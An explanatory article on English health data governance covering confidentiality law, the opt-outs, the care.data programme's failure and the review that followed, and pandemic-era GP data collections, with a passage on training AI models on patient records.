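# Public trust and governance failures in national health data platforms used for AI

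## Health records, their uses and the rules of confidentiality

A national health data platform is a computer system in which a health service pools patient records from hospitals, general practices and other providers. Staff use the records to treat patients and plan services, researchers use them to study disease, and developers use them to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several such programmes have stopped or shrunk after patients, doctors or regulators lost confidence in them. In England, the care.data scheme stopped in February 2014, within weeks of starting its publicity campaign. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods point out in *The social licence for research* (2015) that the scheme ran into trouble even though it was lawful. The rules that made it lawful are easiest to explain by following a single record.

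### One record, four uses

Suppose a general practitioner (GP, the family doctor) refers a woman with breathlessness to her local hospital. A cardiologist reads the referral letter, orders blood tests and a heart scan, and diagnoses heart failure. The hospital now has a record of her name, address, National Health Service (NHS) number, test results and diagnosis.

The first use is her treatment. The hospital is the data controller of its record, which means it decides why and how to use the data, and her GP practice is the controller of its own. The company that supplies the hospital's software is a data processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Nobody asks the woman to sign a form before the cardiologist opens her file, because her consent is implied. The National Data Guardian, an independent statutory adviser on health and care data, explains implied consent with almost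 the same example, in which a patient who accepts a referral expects the hospital doctor to read the notes. Hospitals and practices also have a statutory duty to share a record with each other when this is likely to help the patient's care.

All of this is direct care. The official definition, in NHS Digital's *Appendix 2*, also covers some work away from the bedside. (NHS Digital was the national data body until 2023, when it merged into NHS England, which runs the health service nationally.) A hospital that audits the quality of its own heart clinic is still providing direct care if a professional who treats those patients takes part. An audit across several hospitals is not direct care, and it needs separate approval if it uses confidential records.

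Next, officials want to know how many heart failure patients return to hospital within a month. Using records for this kind of planning is a secondary use, meaning any use beyond the patient's own care. Under section 254 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, the Secretary of State for Health directs NHS England to set up a data collection. NHS England then sends the hospital a notice under section 259, and the hospital must hand over the data. NHS England becomes the controller of the copy, but its own analysts may not browse it freely. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (2023) calls for analysts to use de-identified data where practical, and for internal requests to see identifiable records to be reviewed as rigorously as outside requests.

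A university team then wants to compare two heart drugs. It needs the woman's explicit consent to recruit her into a trial, but not if anonymous statistics would answer the question. If the study needs identifiable records of many thousands of people, perhaps to match hospital admissions with deaths, and asking each of them is impractical, the team can apply for "section 251 support", a permission under the National Health Service Act 2006. This permission allows the hospital to release the records but does not require it to, whereas a section 259 notice does. Many researchers now work instead in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system in which they analyse records without taking copies away.

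Finally, a developer trains an AI model on millions of records, including the woman's, to predict which patients will return to hospital. Training is a secondary use and needs the same kinds of legal ground as research, because the rules depend on the purpose of the work, not the technique. If the hospital later runs the finished model on her record to guide her treatment, that use is direct care.

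AI adds one difficulty: a large model may retain pieces of the records used to train it, whereas a conventional study produces tables and findings that a person can check. The campaign group medConfidential argues, in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), that researchers should build and test such models inside the secure environment and take out only the knowledge they gain. A Health Bill now before Parliament would change the description of national information systems from "collection and analysis" to "processing", and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet gives future use of AI as one reason.

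### Why removing the name is not enough

Before analysts see the woman's record, NHS England can remove her name, address and date of birth and replace her NHS number with a code, or pseudonym. The result, called de-identified data, still has one row for each patient, and hers contains a week in hospital in March and a diagnosis. If the data is linked to her GP record, her row also contains a broken wrist one August and the months in which her two children were born. A colleague who remembers the wrist, the births and the week off work could find the one row that fits and learn everything else in it.

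In *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out* (2019), the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, describes identifying a patient from a pattern of known events on known days as a "jigsaw attack". The attacker doesn't need a name or number. Linking records makes them more useful for research but also more distinctive, which tends to increase the risk to patients. Anyone who holds the encryption key can also reverse the pseudonym, so the RCGP says that coded records remain personal data when held by a body that has the key.

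Data are anonymous in law if nobody can trace them back to a person by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Data protection law, the duty of confidentiality and the national data opt-out do not apply to anonymous data. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that organisations start by imagining a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify somebody. They may ignore purely theoretical risks, but they should consider hackers and rogue employees. Whether data are anonymous is a matter of judgement, and the answer for the same file can depend on who holds it and what else they know.

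### Two layers of law

English law protects a medical record twice over, and each use has to satisfy both layers.

The older set of rules is the common law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case. If a patient tells a doctor something in circumstances where both expect it to stay private, the doctor cannot normally pass it on without the patient's consent. The duty continues after the patient's death. The newer set is data protection law, which consists of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 and covers only living people. It requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data and a data protection impact assessment before high-risk uses. In this assessment, the organisation responsible for the data states how it will use them, who can see them and what safeguards apply.

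Consent means different things under the common law and data protection law. Under the common law it can be implied, as it was when the woman accepted her referral. Under data protection law it must meet a stricter standard, but it is only one lawful basis among several, and NHS bodies usually rely on their public task instead. NHS Digital's *Protecting patient data* notes that consent can satisfy the common law without meeting the data protection standard. A hospital can therefore treat a patient with her consent under the common law but without it under data protection law, which helps to explain why public arguments about "consent" so often go wrong.

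The common law duty of confidentiality is usually the obstacle to secondary uses. Parliament has provided two main ways around it, section 259 notices and section 251. The latter works through regulations made in 2002. Regulation 2 covers cancer, Regulation 3 covers infectious disease and other public health risks, and Regulation 5 covers general medical purposes, including research. Outside these statutes, an organisation can disclose a record if there is an overriding public interest, which is judged case by case.

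The justification for section 251 is practical: according to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, some essential NHS work and medical research could not use anonymous data or realistically obtain consent. Missing patients can also distort results, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* tell applicants to consider whether opt-outs will leave a sample too small or unrepresentative. The objection concerns autonomy, because patients whose records are shared under a legal power have not chosen to share them. The NHS Constitution, the official statement of patients' rights, gives them only a right to ask that their information not be used beyond their own care and to have their objections considered.

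### What each opt-out stops

England has two main opt-outs from secondary use, and they cover different things.

The Type 1 opt-out dates from 2013. A patient gives a form to her GP practice, which then shares her record outside the practice only for direct care. This opt-out does not affect data sharing by hospitals. The national data opt-out dates from 2018, in the aftermath of care.data. A patient can set it online, in the NHS App or by phone, email or post, and a central NHS system records her choice against her NHS number. Before releasing confidential records, an organisation sends its list of NHS numbers to that system, which returns the list without the people who have opted out.

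| Movement of the record | Type 1 opt-out | National data opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| GP practice to a hospital treating the patient | No effect | No effect |
| GP practice to NHS England, under a section 259 notice | Stops it | No effect |
| GP practice to researchers, with section 251 support | Stops it | Normally stops it |
| Hospital to NHS England, under a section 259 notice | No effect | No effect |
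| Hospital to researchers, with section 251 support | No effect | Normally stops it |

A patient who has set both opt-outs therefore cannot keep her hospital record out of NHS England's collections. The public wording is broader than the policy. NHS's *Opt out of sharing your health records* tells patients that the national opt-out will stop organisations sharing their personal data for research and planning "except in certain situations". NHS Digital's guidance for staff, *Understanding the national data opt-out*, says that the opt-out applies only to releases that rely on section 251 support. It does not apply to anonymous data, studies the patient has agreed to join, infectious disease control or disclosures that the law requires, and it does not recall data already released. Some releases with section 251 support are also exempt. NHS England's *Programmes to which the National Data Opt-Out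 should not be applied* includes, for example, a registry of biliary atresia, a rare liver disease of infants.

Government policy has been to merge the Type 1 opt-out into the national opt-out at some point after March 2020. The RCGP warned in 2019 that patients would then lose their only way to stop a section 259 collection from their GP record, and asked for stronger de-identification first. The Type 1 opt-out remains available.

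### Who oversees the system

Parliament has the most power but intervenes least often in individual projects. It passes the statutes that set confidentiality aside and can question ministers in debates and committees. The Health Bill would let ministers make regulations to create a single patient record for everyone in England and to lift the duty of confidentiality for it. *The Single Patient Record*, a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that both Houses would have to approve those regulations.

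The courts can forbid a disclosure or award damages, but only after someone brings a case. Carter and colleagues cite two cases in which judges protected medical trust as a public interest as well as a private one. In *X v Y* (1988) the court stopped a newspaper from using hospital records that identified two doctors with AIDS. In *Campbell v Mirror Group Newspapers* (2004) the House of Lords found for the model Naomi Campbell after a newspaper published details of her treatment for addiction.

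The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can demand information from an organisation, order it to stop or change its use of data, and fine it.

The Confidentiality Advisory Group considers applications for section 251 support and advises on whether the public interest justifies lifting the duty of confidentiality. The Health Research Authority makes the decision for research, and the Secretary of State makes it for other uses. The group's advice is still influential. Its standard condition is that applicants respect opt-outs, and NHS England has a legal duty to have regard to the group's advice on releases of data.

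NHS England also has its own Advisory Group for Data, which reviews requests to use the national collections for secondary purposes, especially novel or contentious ones. Under the 2023 guidance, the chair and most members must be independent, and the group should publish minutes that record any dissent a member wants noted. It reports to an NHS England executive and cannot veto a release. The Health Bill may also weaken the group's position. NHS England must have regard to the guidance that calls for the group, but the bill would move NHS England's data functions to the Secretary of State, who would have no equivalent duty to have regard to their own guidance. The bill would also end the yearly report that NHS England must make on how well it has carried out those functions, on the ground that Parliament can question the Secretary of State directly. The bill had not yet passed on 1 December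 2026, according to PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it from the start* (2026).

The National Data Guardian has the widest remit and the fewest powers. The Guardian gives advice and challenge across health and social care, but is not a regulator and cannot investigate or enforce. Much of that advice rests on the National Data Guardian's *The Eight Caldicott Principles* (2020), which apply to direct care and secondary use alike:

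1. Justify every purpose for using confidential information.
2. Use it only when necessary.
3. Use the minimum necessary.
4. Limit access to people who strictly need to know.
5. Make sure that everyone with access understands their responsibilities.
6. Comply with the law.
7. Treat the duty to share information for individual care as equal in importance to the duty to protect confidentiality.
8. Inform patients how the service uses their information, so that there are "no surprises".

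Each NHS organisation also has a Caldicott Guardian, a senior person responsible for confidentiality. Obeying the law and avoiding surprises are separate obligations on the list, and a programme can easily obey the law and still surprise patients.

### Public consent

Even if the law permits a health data programme, it needs enough acceptance from patients and doctors to keep going. This public consent is separate from each patient's legal consent, and academics call it a social licence. The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term in the 1950s for the latitude society gives to a profession. Writers on business later applied it to mining companies, which could comply with every regulation and still face costly opposition from people living nearby.

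Carter and colleagues applied the idea of a social licence to health data to explain care.data. They argue that few people who take part in medical research study the consent form closely. Participants rely on cues such as a doctor they trust, an institution with a good name, or a purpose that sounds worthwhile. Care.data supplied poor cues because it gave patients weak grounds for confidence in its safeguards, changed the GP's role from keeping patients' information confidential to supplying data, and mixed public benefit with an aim of economic growth. They conclude that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy", and name three conditions for a licence: reciprocity, no exploitation, and service of the public good.

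The weakness of the idea is that it is hard to tell in advance whether a programme has a social licence, because nobody issues one. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, which represents medical researchers, argued that patients were more willing to share records than cautious regulators assumed, and urged the system to be bold. Carter and colleagues read this as a claim that the social licence allowed more than the rules did. They reply that much of the evidence on public support came from people who had agreed to a particular study, often of a disease that mattered to them, and that it was never clear their goodwill would extend to a monthly extraction of everyone's GP record. That seems right to me about care.data, though it is an explanation made after the event rather than a test of the idea.

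In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that anyone asked whether they trust schoolteachers ought to reply, "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus, which is a reason to be wary of general measures of trust. Similarly, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2023), in *Data-driven research and healthcare*, observe that the NHS is among the most trusted institutions in Britain, but that this trust does not seem to extend to its sharing of data with private companies.

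O'Neill argues that institutions should aim for trustworthiness rather than more trust, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. She breaks trustworthiness down into competence, honesty and reliability. Other people give trust, so an institution cannot rebuild it alone. It can only behave well and offer evidence that others can use. The best evidence, she suggests, is to make oneself vulnerable to the other party, as a shop does when it takes back socks without asking questions. An opt-out is similar because it lets patients withdraw from a programme that disappoints them. By that standard, the national data opt-out is a limited guarantee, because it does not apply to many uses and cannot bring back a record that has already been shared.

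## care.data and the new opt-out, 2013 to 2018

When NHS England announced care.data in 2013, England already had a national database of hospital care, the Hospital Episode Statistics (HES). The NHS began collecting HES in the 1980s, and they hold a coded entry for every hospital admission, but no prescriptions or test results. For a patient with heart failure, HES show the week she spent in hospital but not which drugs her GP had prescribed or how her blood pressure had changed in the months before. Care.data would have added such information by copying part of every GP record in England each month and joining it to the patient's hospital entries.

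There was a good case for care.data. NHS England's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2014) argues that the health service can tell whether it gives everyone good care only by analysing detailed data about that care. Linked records would help it to copy the best services and act quickly on the worst. *Care.data and access to UK health records*, a 2015 case study by Presser, Hruskova and colleagues, reports that supporters also hoped to detect the side effects of drugs and compare surgical units. HES offered a precedent, as the NHS credits them with a key part in introducing targeted bowel cancer screening in 2006.

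### What the programme would have collected

Each month an automated service would have taken the patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations and referrals from the GP's computer, along with measurements such as blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol. According to Presser and colleagues, NHS England excluded HIV status, sexually transmitted infections, abortions, IVF treatment, marital status, complaints, convictions and abuse. Lewis (2013), presenting the design for NHS England, promised that the extract would contain no names, addresses or free text. It would still include each patient's NHS number, date of birth, gender and postcode. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the national data body that became NHS Digital in 2016, needed all four identifiers to match each GP record to the right hospital entries.

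The records would therefore have left the surgery in identifiable form, and the HSCIC would have removed the identifiers after linking the records. NHS England's (2013) announcement of the technical specification referred to "anonymised patient information", which at best described the data most users would see.

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed NHS England to direct the HSCIC to set up the collection, and section 259 allowed the HSCIC to require the records from every practice. Neither the GP nor the patient had to consent, and the Act gave patients no right to object. The opt-outs depended on a promise from the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, that the NHS would respect objections except in special circumstances such as a civil emergency. The Data Protection Act 1998 still required each practice, as data controller, to tell patients about the new use of their records.

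The HSCIC sorted its planned releases by colour. Green data were totals and averages that anyone could see, amber data were de-identified records for approved analysts, and red data identified patients. NHS bodies, universities, think tanks, drug companies and other private firms could apply. An HSCIC committee, the Data Access Advisory Group, checked each applicant's security and stated purpose, but Presser and colleagues found its criteria for judging a purpose unclear. NHS England tightened the rules on red data shortly before launch. Digital Health News' *Care.data safeguards detailed* (2014) reported that researchers would not get identifiable care.data records through section 251 support while the programme was establishing trust. In July 2013 NHS England had proposed cutting the researchers' charge for data to £1. Digital Health News' *GP extract to care.data starts in March* reported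 that this was still unsettled late that year.

### The leaflet and the pause

The first timetable was very fast. NHS England's business plan aimed to have 75% of practices supplying a full extract by September 2013, according to Digital Health News' *Care.data implemented this month*. The doctors' trade union, the British Medical Association (BMA), and the Royal College of General Practitioners had helped to write the specification, but this did not win over ordinary practices. In August 2013 a letter gave GPs eight weeks to inform their patients, with no extra money or staff. GPs who handed over records without telling patients risked a claim under the Data Protection Act, but refusing to hand them over would breach the 2012 Act. Some local committees representing GPs considered a boycott. In October NHS England promised a £2 million publicity campaign.

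The main product of that campaign was a leaflet, "Better information means better care", which Royal Mail was to deliver to 26.5 million homes in January 2014. It told patients that they could opt out and advised them to speak to their GP practice, but did not include a form. The leaflet was unaddressed, and in some homes it arrived inside takeaway menus. An independent oversight panel under Dame Fiona Caldicott, later the first National Data Guardian, had advised NHS England that the leaflet was not fit for purpose, but the text had already gone to the printers. *Big Health Data*, a 2016 BMJ article by van Staa, Goldacre and colleagues, adds that the leaflet did not mention the benefits to research or clearly explain how data would be shared with companies. In a BBC poll of 860 adults that February, only 29% remembered receiving it.

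Patients who did go to their GP could register a Type 1 opt-out, a Type 2 objection, or both. With a Type 2 objection, they told the HSCIC not to pass on identifiable information about them, from any source, for purposes beyond direct care. The practice recorded each objection as a code on its own computer. Under the original design, patients who had not objected by the launch could not withdraw records that the HSCIC had already collected. Neither could children whose parents had allowed their records to be collected.

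Many GPs themselves had doubts about the scheme. In a January 2014 survey of 400 GPs, 41% said they would personally opt out and another 16% were undecided. Presser and colleagues attribute some of this to how GPs see the record, which contains details of a patient's private life as well as test results. Hospital consultants in the BMA tended to be more favourable, but the BMA's annual meeting voted that summer to call for a halt.

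In February 2014 the argument moved to data that the NHS had already released. A working party of actuaries had used hospital records to study the pricing of critical illness insurance, and the HSCIC admitted that patient data had gone to insurers. None of it came from care.data, which had not yet collected anything. But the HSCIC would hold the GP records, and it had inherited many of its staff and procedures from the organisation that released the hospital data. That month NHS England postponed the extraction of GP records for six months. Tim Kelsey, the director in charge, acknowledged that the programme was close to "a crisis in public trust". In March newspapers reported that PA Consulting had obtained the entire HES dataset, and that data had been uploaded to Google's servers for analysis.

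### What the Partridge review found

The HSCIC's board asked one of its non-executive directors, Sir Nick Partridge, to find out what data its predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, had released between April 2005 and March 2013. He hired the accountants PwC, who in six weeks listed 3,059 releases from which someone might have identified a patient. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) breaks them down by recipient.

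| Recipient | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 879 | 29% |
| Department of Health and wider NHS | 827 | 27% |
| Private companies | 588 | 19% |
| Public corporations, such as the Audit Commission | 358 | 12% |
| Research organisations, charities and professional bodies | 259 | 8% |
| Other government departments, agencies and public bodies | 122 | 4% |
| Named individuals | 24 | 1% |
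| Unknown | 2 | under 0.1% |

The two unknown recipients attracted the most attention. PwC suggested that one release could have been an internal request at the company that had managed HES, but could not confirm this. It thought the other had probably gone to a health service employee doing research in north-west England. Partridge was not satisfied with that and wrote that the system was never "meant to rely on a maybe".

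The sample tests matter more, because they show how the ordinary process worked. PwC's *Data Release Review* (2014) covers about a tenth of the releases. For identifiable or sensitive data, the auditors found the required committee approval in 109 of 118 cases, or 92%. All nine failures concerned HES. A contractor, Northgate, ran HES releases until 2009, and the auditors could not confirm approval for any of the seven they tested from that period. They confirmed approval for 28 of 30 later releases, bringing the HES total to 28 of 37, or 76%. HES made up more than half of all listed releases. The auditors also found ethics approval for only 46 of 60 medical research projects. Nine studies were receiving death records without the required legal clearance from the Office for National Statistics, and the HSCIC suspended them.

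PwC concluded that these exceptions did not indicate "significant or systemic failings", but could not tell whether approval had never been given or only the paperwork was missing. In *Patching HSCIC's holes* (2014), the campaign group medConfidential described the same figures as evidence of systemic failures over eight years. Partridge took a position between the two, writing that it was not clear whether every release had served an appropriate purpose. His caution seems justified, because the auditors checked procedures but not whether recipients had used the data as agreed or destroyed them afterwards. The auditors found no record of a patient complaining about an improper release, but patients could hardly have complained about releases they did not know about.

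Partridge also corrected the claim that insurers had been browsing individuals' medical notes. The HES extracts consisted of codes and numbers, usually without names and addresses. Three reinsurance companies held four agreements that let them keep using such data until 2015 and 2016, and the HSCIC's chief executive wrote to ask them to delete it early. The review also found that between 2008 and 2013 police and immigration authorities had made 28,744 requests to trace people through the NHS's register of patients, and that staff had traced at least 10,647 of them. Most of the successful traces on record were for the UK Border Agency. The authorities received no clinical information from the register.

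Some reforms followed quickly. The Care Act 2014 limited releases to purposes that benefit health or social care, and the HSCIC began to publish a quarterly register of releases. Partridge's nine recommendations included a single process for requests, a proper audit function and one standard agreement with clear sanctions. He also told the HSCIC to find a way for researchers to use data without taking copies, which the NHS later attempted through secure data environments. In November 2015 the HSCIC set out plans for a new independent group to advise on releases, with Caldicott nominating its chair (HSCIC, 2015).

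### Two years of pathfinders

The pause was meant to last six months but continued until the programme ended. In April 2014 Kelsey announced a trial in 100 to 500 practices, and in October NHS England chose four "pathfinder" areas: Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen. They had 265 practices and 2 million patients, and were to test addressed letters, emails and text messages before any wider extraction. Presser and colleagues complain that NHS England did not explain why it chose these areas or how it would judge success, and had no plan in case the new methods also failed.

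In May 2015, NHS England drafted new legal directions for the pathfinder practices to replace those of 2013 (NHS England, 2015), but according to medConfidential, the HSCIC's board rejected them in July. In September, Hunt commissioned two reviews of data security and consent, and the programme waited for the results. Digital Health News reported in *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015) that the programme had still extracted no GP data by that November. NHS England closed the programme in July 2016.

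### The objections that nobody applied

Meanwhile, the NHS was not respecting the Type 2 objections that patients had made in 2013 and 2014, though the patients assumed it was. These objections were supposed to cover hospital data, which the HSCIC continued to release throughout the pause. But the objection codes stayed on GPs' computers, and nobody ever sent the HSCIC a list of the patients concerned.

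The Information Commissioner's Office described the problem in a letter of 11 November 2015, which the HSCIC published with its board papers. No one had issued the HSCIC a direction to collect the objections. The code was also badly worded and, if applied literally, could have stopped data reaching services such as cancer screening. The regulator accepted these difficulties but still found a breach of the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which requires fair and lawful processing. Patients who had opted out could reasonably expect the HSCIC to leave their data out of its releases. About 700,000 patients were affected, according to the letter.

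The regulator could have issued an enforcement notice but instead proposed an undertaking, a formal promise without statutory force, because the HSCIC had cooperated. The HSCIC had planned to apply the objections by January 2016 but missed that date while it waited for the Department of Health to settle the rules. Hunt issued the direction on 14 April, and the new system started on 29 April. The HSCIC's *Minute of Chair’s Action* (2016) gives 14 October as the deadline for full compliance.

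The estimate of 700,000 objections proved much too low once the HSCIC could count them. HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016) reports that 2.2% of more than 56 million patients had objected, which The Register (2016) put at 1.2 million people. The following month, HSCIC's *Care Information Choices* (2016) also counted 1,461,877 Type 1 codes, though a patient with records at two practices could be counted twice. These figures cover only people who learned of the opt-out and visited or wrote to their GP, so they are weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

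Even then, an objection did less than most patients would have expected. HSCIC (2016) told campaigners that it would not apply Type 2 objections to data released in anonymised form, and it counted pseudonymised HES extracts as anonymised. The campaigners protested in medConfidential's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016) that this fell far short of what the public had been led to expect. The regulator replied in ICO's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016) that an extract could count as anonymised under the controls NHS Digital attached to each release, depending on the data and the recipient. NHS Digital used a different encryption key for each purpose, and its contracts banned recipients from linking the data without permission or trying to identify anyone. The regulator told NHS Digital to keep testing its methods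 against new threats.

This is hard to reconcile with what Partridge had told patients two years earlier, that data released under these agreements "is not anonymised" because someone might identify a person by linking it to other data. Both positions are defensible, because Partridge was describing the file alone, while the regulator was judging it together with the contract governing its use. But if a patient had objected to keep her hospital history from companies, they could still receive a pseudonymised copy.

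In February 2017, the ICO's *Statement on NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) follow-up report* (2017) reported reasonable progress. But TPP, a supplier of GP software, failed to send on 150,000 Type 2 objections that patients made between March 2015 and June 2018. According to NHS Digital, quoted in a later ICO decision, these patients' data went into clinical audit and research until 26 June 2018. The regulator's follow-up did not catch the error, presumably because it examined only how NHS Digital handled the objections it received.

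### Why the programme failed

NHS England treated the collapse mainly as a failure of communication, so the pathfinders tested letters and text messages. The history of the leaflet offers plenty of evidence for that view. Van Staa and colleagues also cite focus groups in which people became more willing to share their records after learning more about how researchers use those records.

Poor communication does not seem to fully explain why people were worried, however, because GPs knew more about the scheme than almost anyone, and two in five of those surveyed planned to opt out. Vezyridis and Timmons looked at the question more closely in *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*. In 2016 they interviewed 27 people: 11 researchers who worked with health records, 7 GPs and 9 citizens who had opted out or campaigned against care.data. They found the citizens through social media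 and a patient group's newsletters. The interviews lasted 55 minutes on average.

No one interviewed rejected research with NHS records in principle, and some citizens said they might opt back in if the programme improved. They wanted to know who would use the data and who would profit, and they saw opting out as a way to protect the NHS as well as themselves. The news about hospital data had strongly influenced them. One described the public's reaction to learning that the NHS had shared such data for 25 years: "what do you mean, this is what we've been doing for 25 years?" These accounts do not fit the criticism, sometimes made of people who opt out, that they are free riders who benefit from medical research but leave others to supply the data.

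The study shows that some people opted out because they understood the programme, and a clearer leaflet would not have changed their minds. However, the nine citizens in the study, some of them campaigners and most of them older and well educated, are not representative of the 1.2 million people who objected. Many of those objectors may have disliked the idea of anyone reading their notes.

People were angry about commercial use, but the interviews suggest a narrower objection than the headlines did. Vezyridis and Timmons report that secrecy about the deals and doubt that any benefit would return to the NHS alienated people more than profit alone. Some feared that companies would use the data to market expensive drugs or select healthy customers for insurance. Within months, Parliament addressed some of these concerns in the Care Act, which barred releases that did not benefit health or care.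 Care.data still could not restart, so commercial use is unlikely to have been the only obstacle.

Others blame default inclusion. Three quarters of GPs in one 2014 poll wanted patients to opt in instead, and one researcher told Vezyridis and Timmons that everyone was afraid to ask because many people would say no. An all-party group of MPs and peers reported in November 2014 that most of the public preferred an opt-out, since it gives larger and more representative datasets. That finding deserves some caution because the group consulted mainly charities, royal colleges and researchers who already supported data sharing. A better argument against blaming the default is that HES had included everyone for decades without a revolt. Default inclusion did make the other faults worse, because treating silence as agreement depends on people knowing they can opt out, and most of those polled could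 not remember the leaflet.

Weak governance explains more of the failure than any of these. In January 2014 the HSCIC could not have written a leaflet that was both honest and reassuring, because it did not know where all of its predecessor's releases had gone, could not show that recipients had deleted old data, and had no means of applying one of the two objections patients could make. Presser and colleagues give similar weight to poor management, weak protection of anonymity and unclear rules on access, and they concluded in 2015 that NHS England should not launch the programme in its existing form. Van Staa and colleagues fault the underlying design, which sent copies of records to researchers' own computers, where nobody could easily audit how the records were used.

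### What the closure cost research

The direct loss was a national dataset linking GP and hospital records. Researchers still had databases drawn from some practices, but these were also affected. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government research service, had planned to link GP records to hospital data and around 50 disease registries for the whole of England, but van Staa and colleagues report that this plan stalled too. A researcher at another database told Vezyridis and Timmons that some organisations had withdrawn their consent to take part and that it had become difficult to promote the database to new organisations.

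Access to existing data also slowed. One researcher recalled that the same sources had been much easier to obtain five years earlier. Some of this was justified, since the nine suspended studies should never have received death records without clearance. Several researchers told Vezyridis and Timmons that the stricter checks were right, and one compared them to washing one's hands before dinner.

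The objections stayed in force after the programme ended. People had objected because of a plan to collect GP records, but a Type 2 objection covered everything the HSCIC held. From April 2016, studies that needed identifiable hospital data lost about 1 patient in 45, although care.data had never collected those patients' records. The loss would be small in most studies, but it could matter in research on a rare disease or in areas where many people had opted out.

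### The 2016 review and the national opt-out

The two reviews that Hunt had commissioned appeared in July 2016, and NHS England closed care.data as they came out. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, had examined data security across the NHS while Caldicott worked on new security standards (Perrin, 2016, *Using NHS data to improve health*). She proposed ten standards and a simpler opt-out, and asked the government to put her role into law. She also recommended a penalty for people who deliberately re-identify anonymised data, and the Data Protection Act 2018 made doing so a crime.

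The national data opt-out started on 25 May 2018, and NHS Digital converted existing Type 2 objections automatically. Patients could now record their choice directly with a national service and change it at any time. Previously, a patient had to persuade their practice to enter the right code, which the practice's software then had to send to the HSCIC. The first 1.2 million objections, and later the 150,000 at TPP, had been held up between the practice and the HSCIC. A Type 2 objection had also bound only the HSCIC, but organisations across health and social care would have to apply the new opt-out to their own data releases over the following years.

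The National Data Guardian also gained a firmer legal footing. Hunt had appointed Caldicott to the post in 2014, but it had no basis in statute, and a later minister could have abolished it without asking Parliament. The Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018 made the post permanent and obliged public bodies to have regard to the Guardian's published guidance. Caldicott's panel had warned that the leaflet was unfit, and NHS England had sent it anyway. After the Act, a public body would need a reason to depart from the Guardian's formal guidance, but the Guardian still would not have had the power to block the leaflet.

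The new opt-out had other defects. It still exempted anonymised data, including pseudonymised extracts that NHS Digital judged to be anonymous, and it offered a single choice covering both research and planning. A patient willing to share data with a university studying heart failure but not with a drug company had to accept both or refuse both. The people Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed had wanted finer control, and van Staa and colleagues had recommended "dynamic consent", in which patients see who has used their data and change their preferences for particular uses. Such a system would be more expensive and harder to explain, and different patients could be missing from the data for each study.

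Patients were still included by default, and the legal power that care.data had relied on was still in force. Only the older Type 1 opt-out would keep a GP record out of another collection like care.data, and patients had to ask their GP for it.

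## Pandemic powers and the second GP data collection, 2020 to 2021

In May 2020, less than four years after care.data closed, NHS Digital began collecting patient records from every GP practice in England. This time, GPs' representatives had asked for the collection. Covid-19 had created an urgent demand for data, and the government had changed confidentiality rules to meet it.

### The duty to share

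Regulation 3 of the 2002 Control of Patient Information (COPI) regulations already allowed health bodies to use identifiable records without consent to control infectious disease. It also let the Secretary of State require them to do so. Early in the pandemic, the Secretary of State imposed that requirement through four notices, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Officials called these COPI notices.

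The general notice covered health service providers, GP practices, local authorities and the health department's agencies. For example, a practice now had to give a public health team the names of patients at risk from the virus if the team needed them. The team could use the names only for a "COVID-19 purpose", but the government defined this broadly. The definition in the final version, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under regulation 3(4)* (2022), includes research, planning and the pandemic's indirect effects on access to care, and is explicitly not exhaustive.

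The government extended the notices several times before they expired on 30 June 2022. NHS England's *Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 (COPI) COPI Notice Exit* (2022) required organisations to then find another legal basis or stop using the data and delete it, unless the Covid-19 Inquiry might need it. Public bodies could still track the disease under Regulation 3, but most researchers would need patients' consent or section 251 support. A narrower notice continued for OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing GP records where they are stored.

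### The pandemic GP dataset

The expiry did not affect the pandemic GP dataset, GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (GDPPR), which rests on a separate legal direction. NHS Digital used the General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) to copy data from practices. GPs were struggling with requests for Covid-19 data, so a joint committee of the BMA and the RCGP asked NHS Digital to take over. The committee backed the plan on 15 April 2020, according to NHS England's *GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (COVID-19) (GDPPR)*, and the first extraction followed in May.

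Under a section 259 notice, practices sent each patient's name, address, NHS number and date of birth, along with coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, treatments and vaccinations relevant to Covid-19. Care.data would have left out names and full addresses, so the pandemic dataset was more intrusive in that respect.

Its limits were also stricter. NHS England (2026) states that organisations may use the data only for Covid-19 purposes and that it consults the BMA and the RCGP on every request for access. The law does not require NHS England to respect Type 1 opt-outs, but it does so by agreement with both bodies and the National Data Guardian. It decides case by case whether to apply the national data opt-out to releases.

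NHS staff soon used the data to find vulnerable people and organise vaccinations. The data also supported the University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial, which found that the steroid dexamethasone saved the lives of some patients in hospital with Covid-19. But the collection had no fixed end date, and it was still running in 2026, when the government opened it to other research for which patients had given explicit consent.

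### Palantir and the Covid-19 Datastore

NHS England set up the Covid-19 Datastore in March 2020 to combine data about the pandemic and NHS resources. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, the London AI company Faculty and the American data analysis company Palantir were involved at first, according to Robotics Law Journal (2021). Palantir supplied its Foundry software to join and clean data from different sources and display the results.

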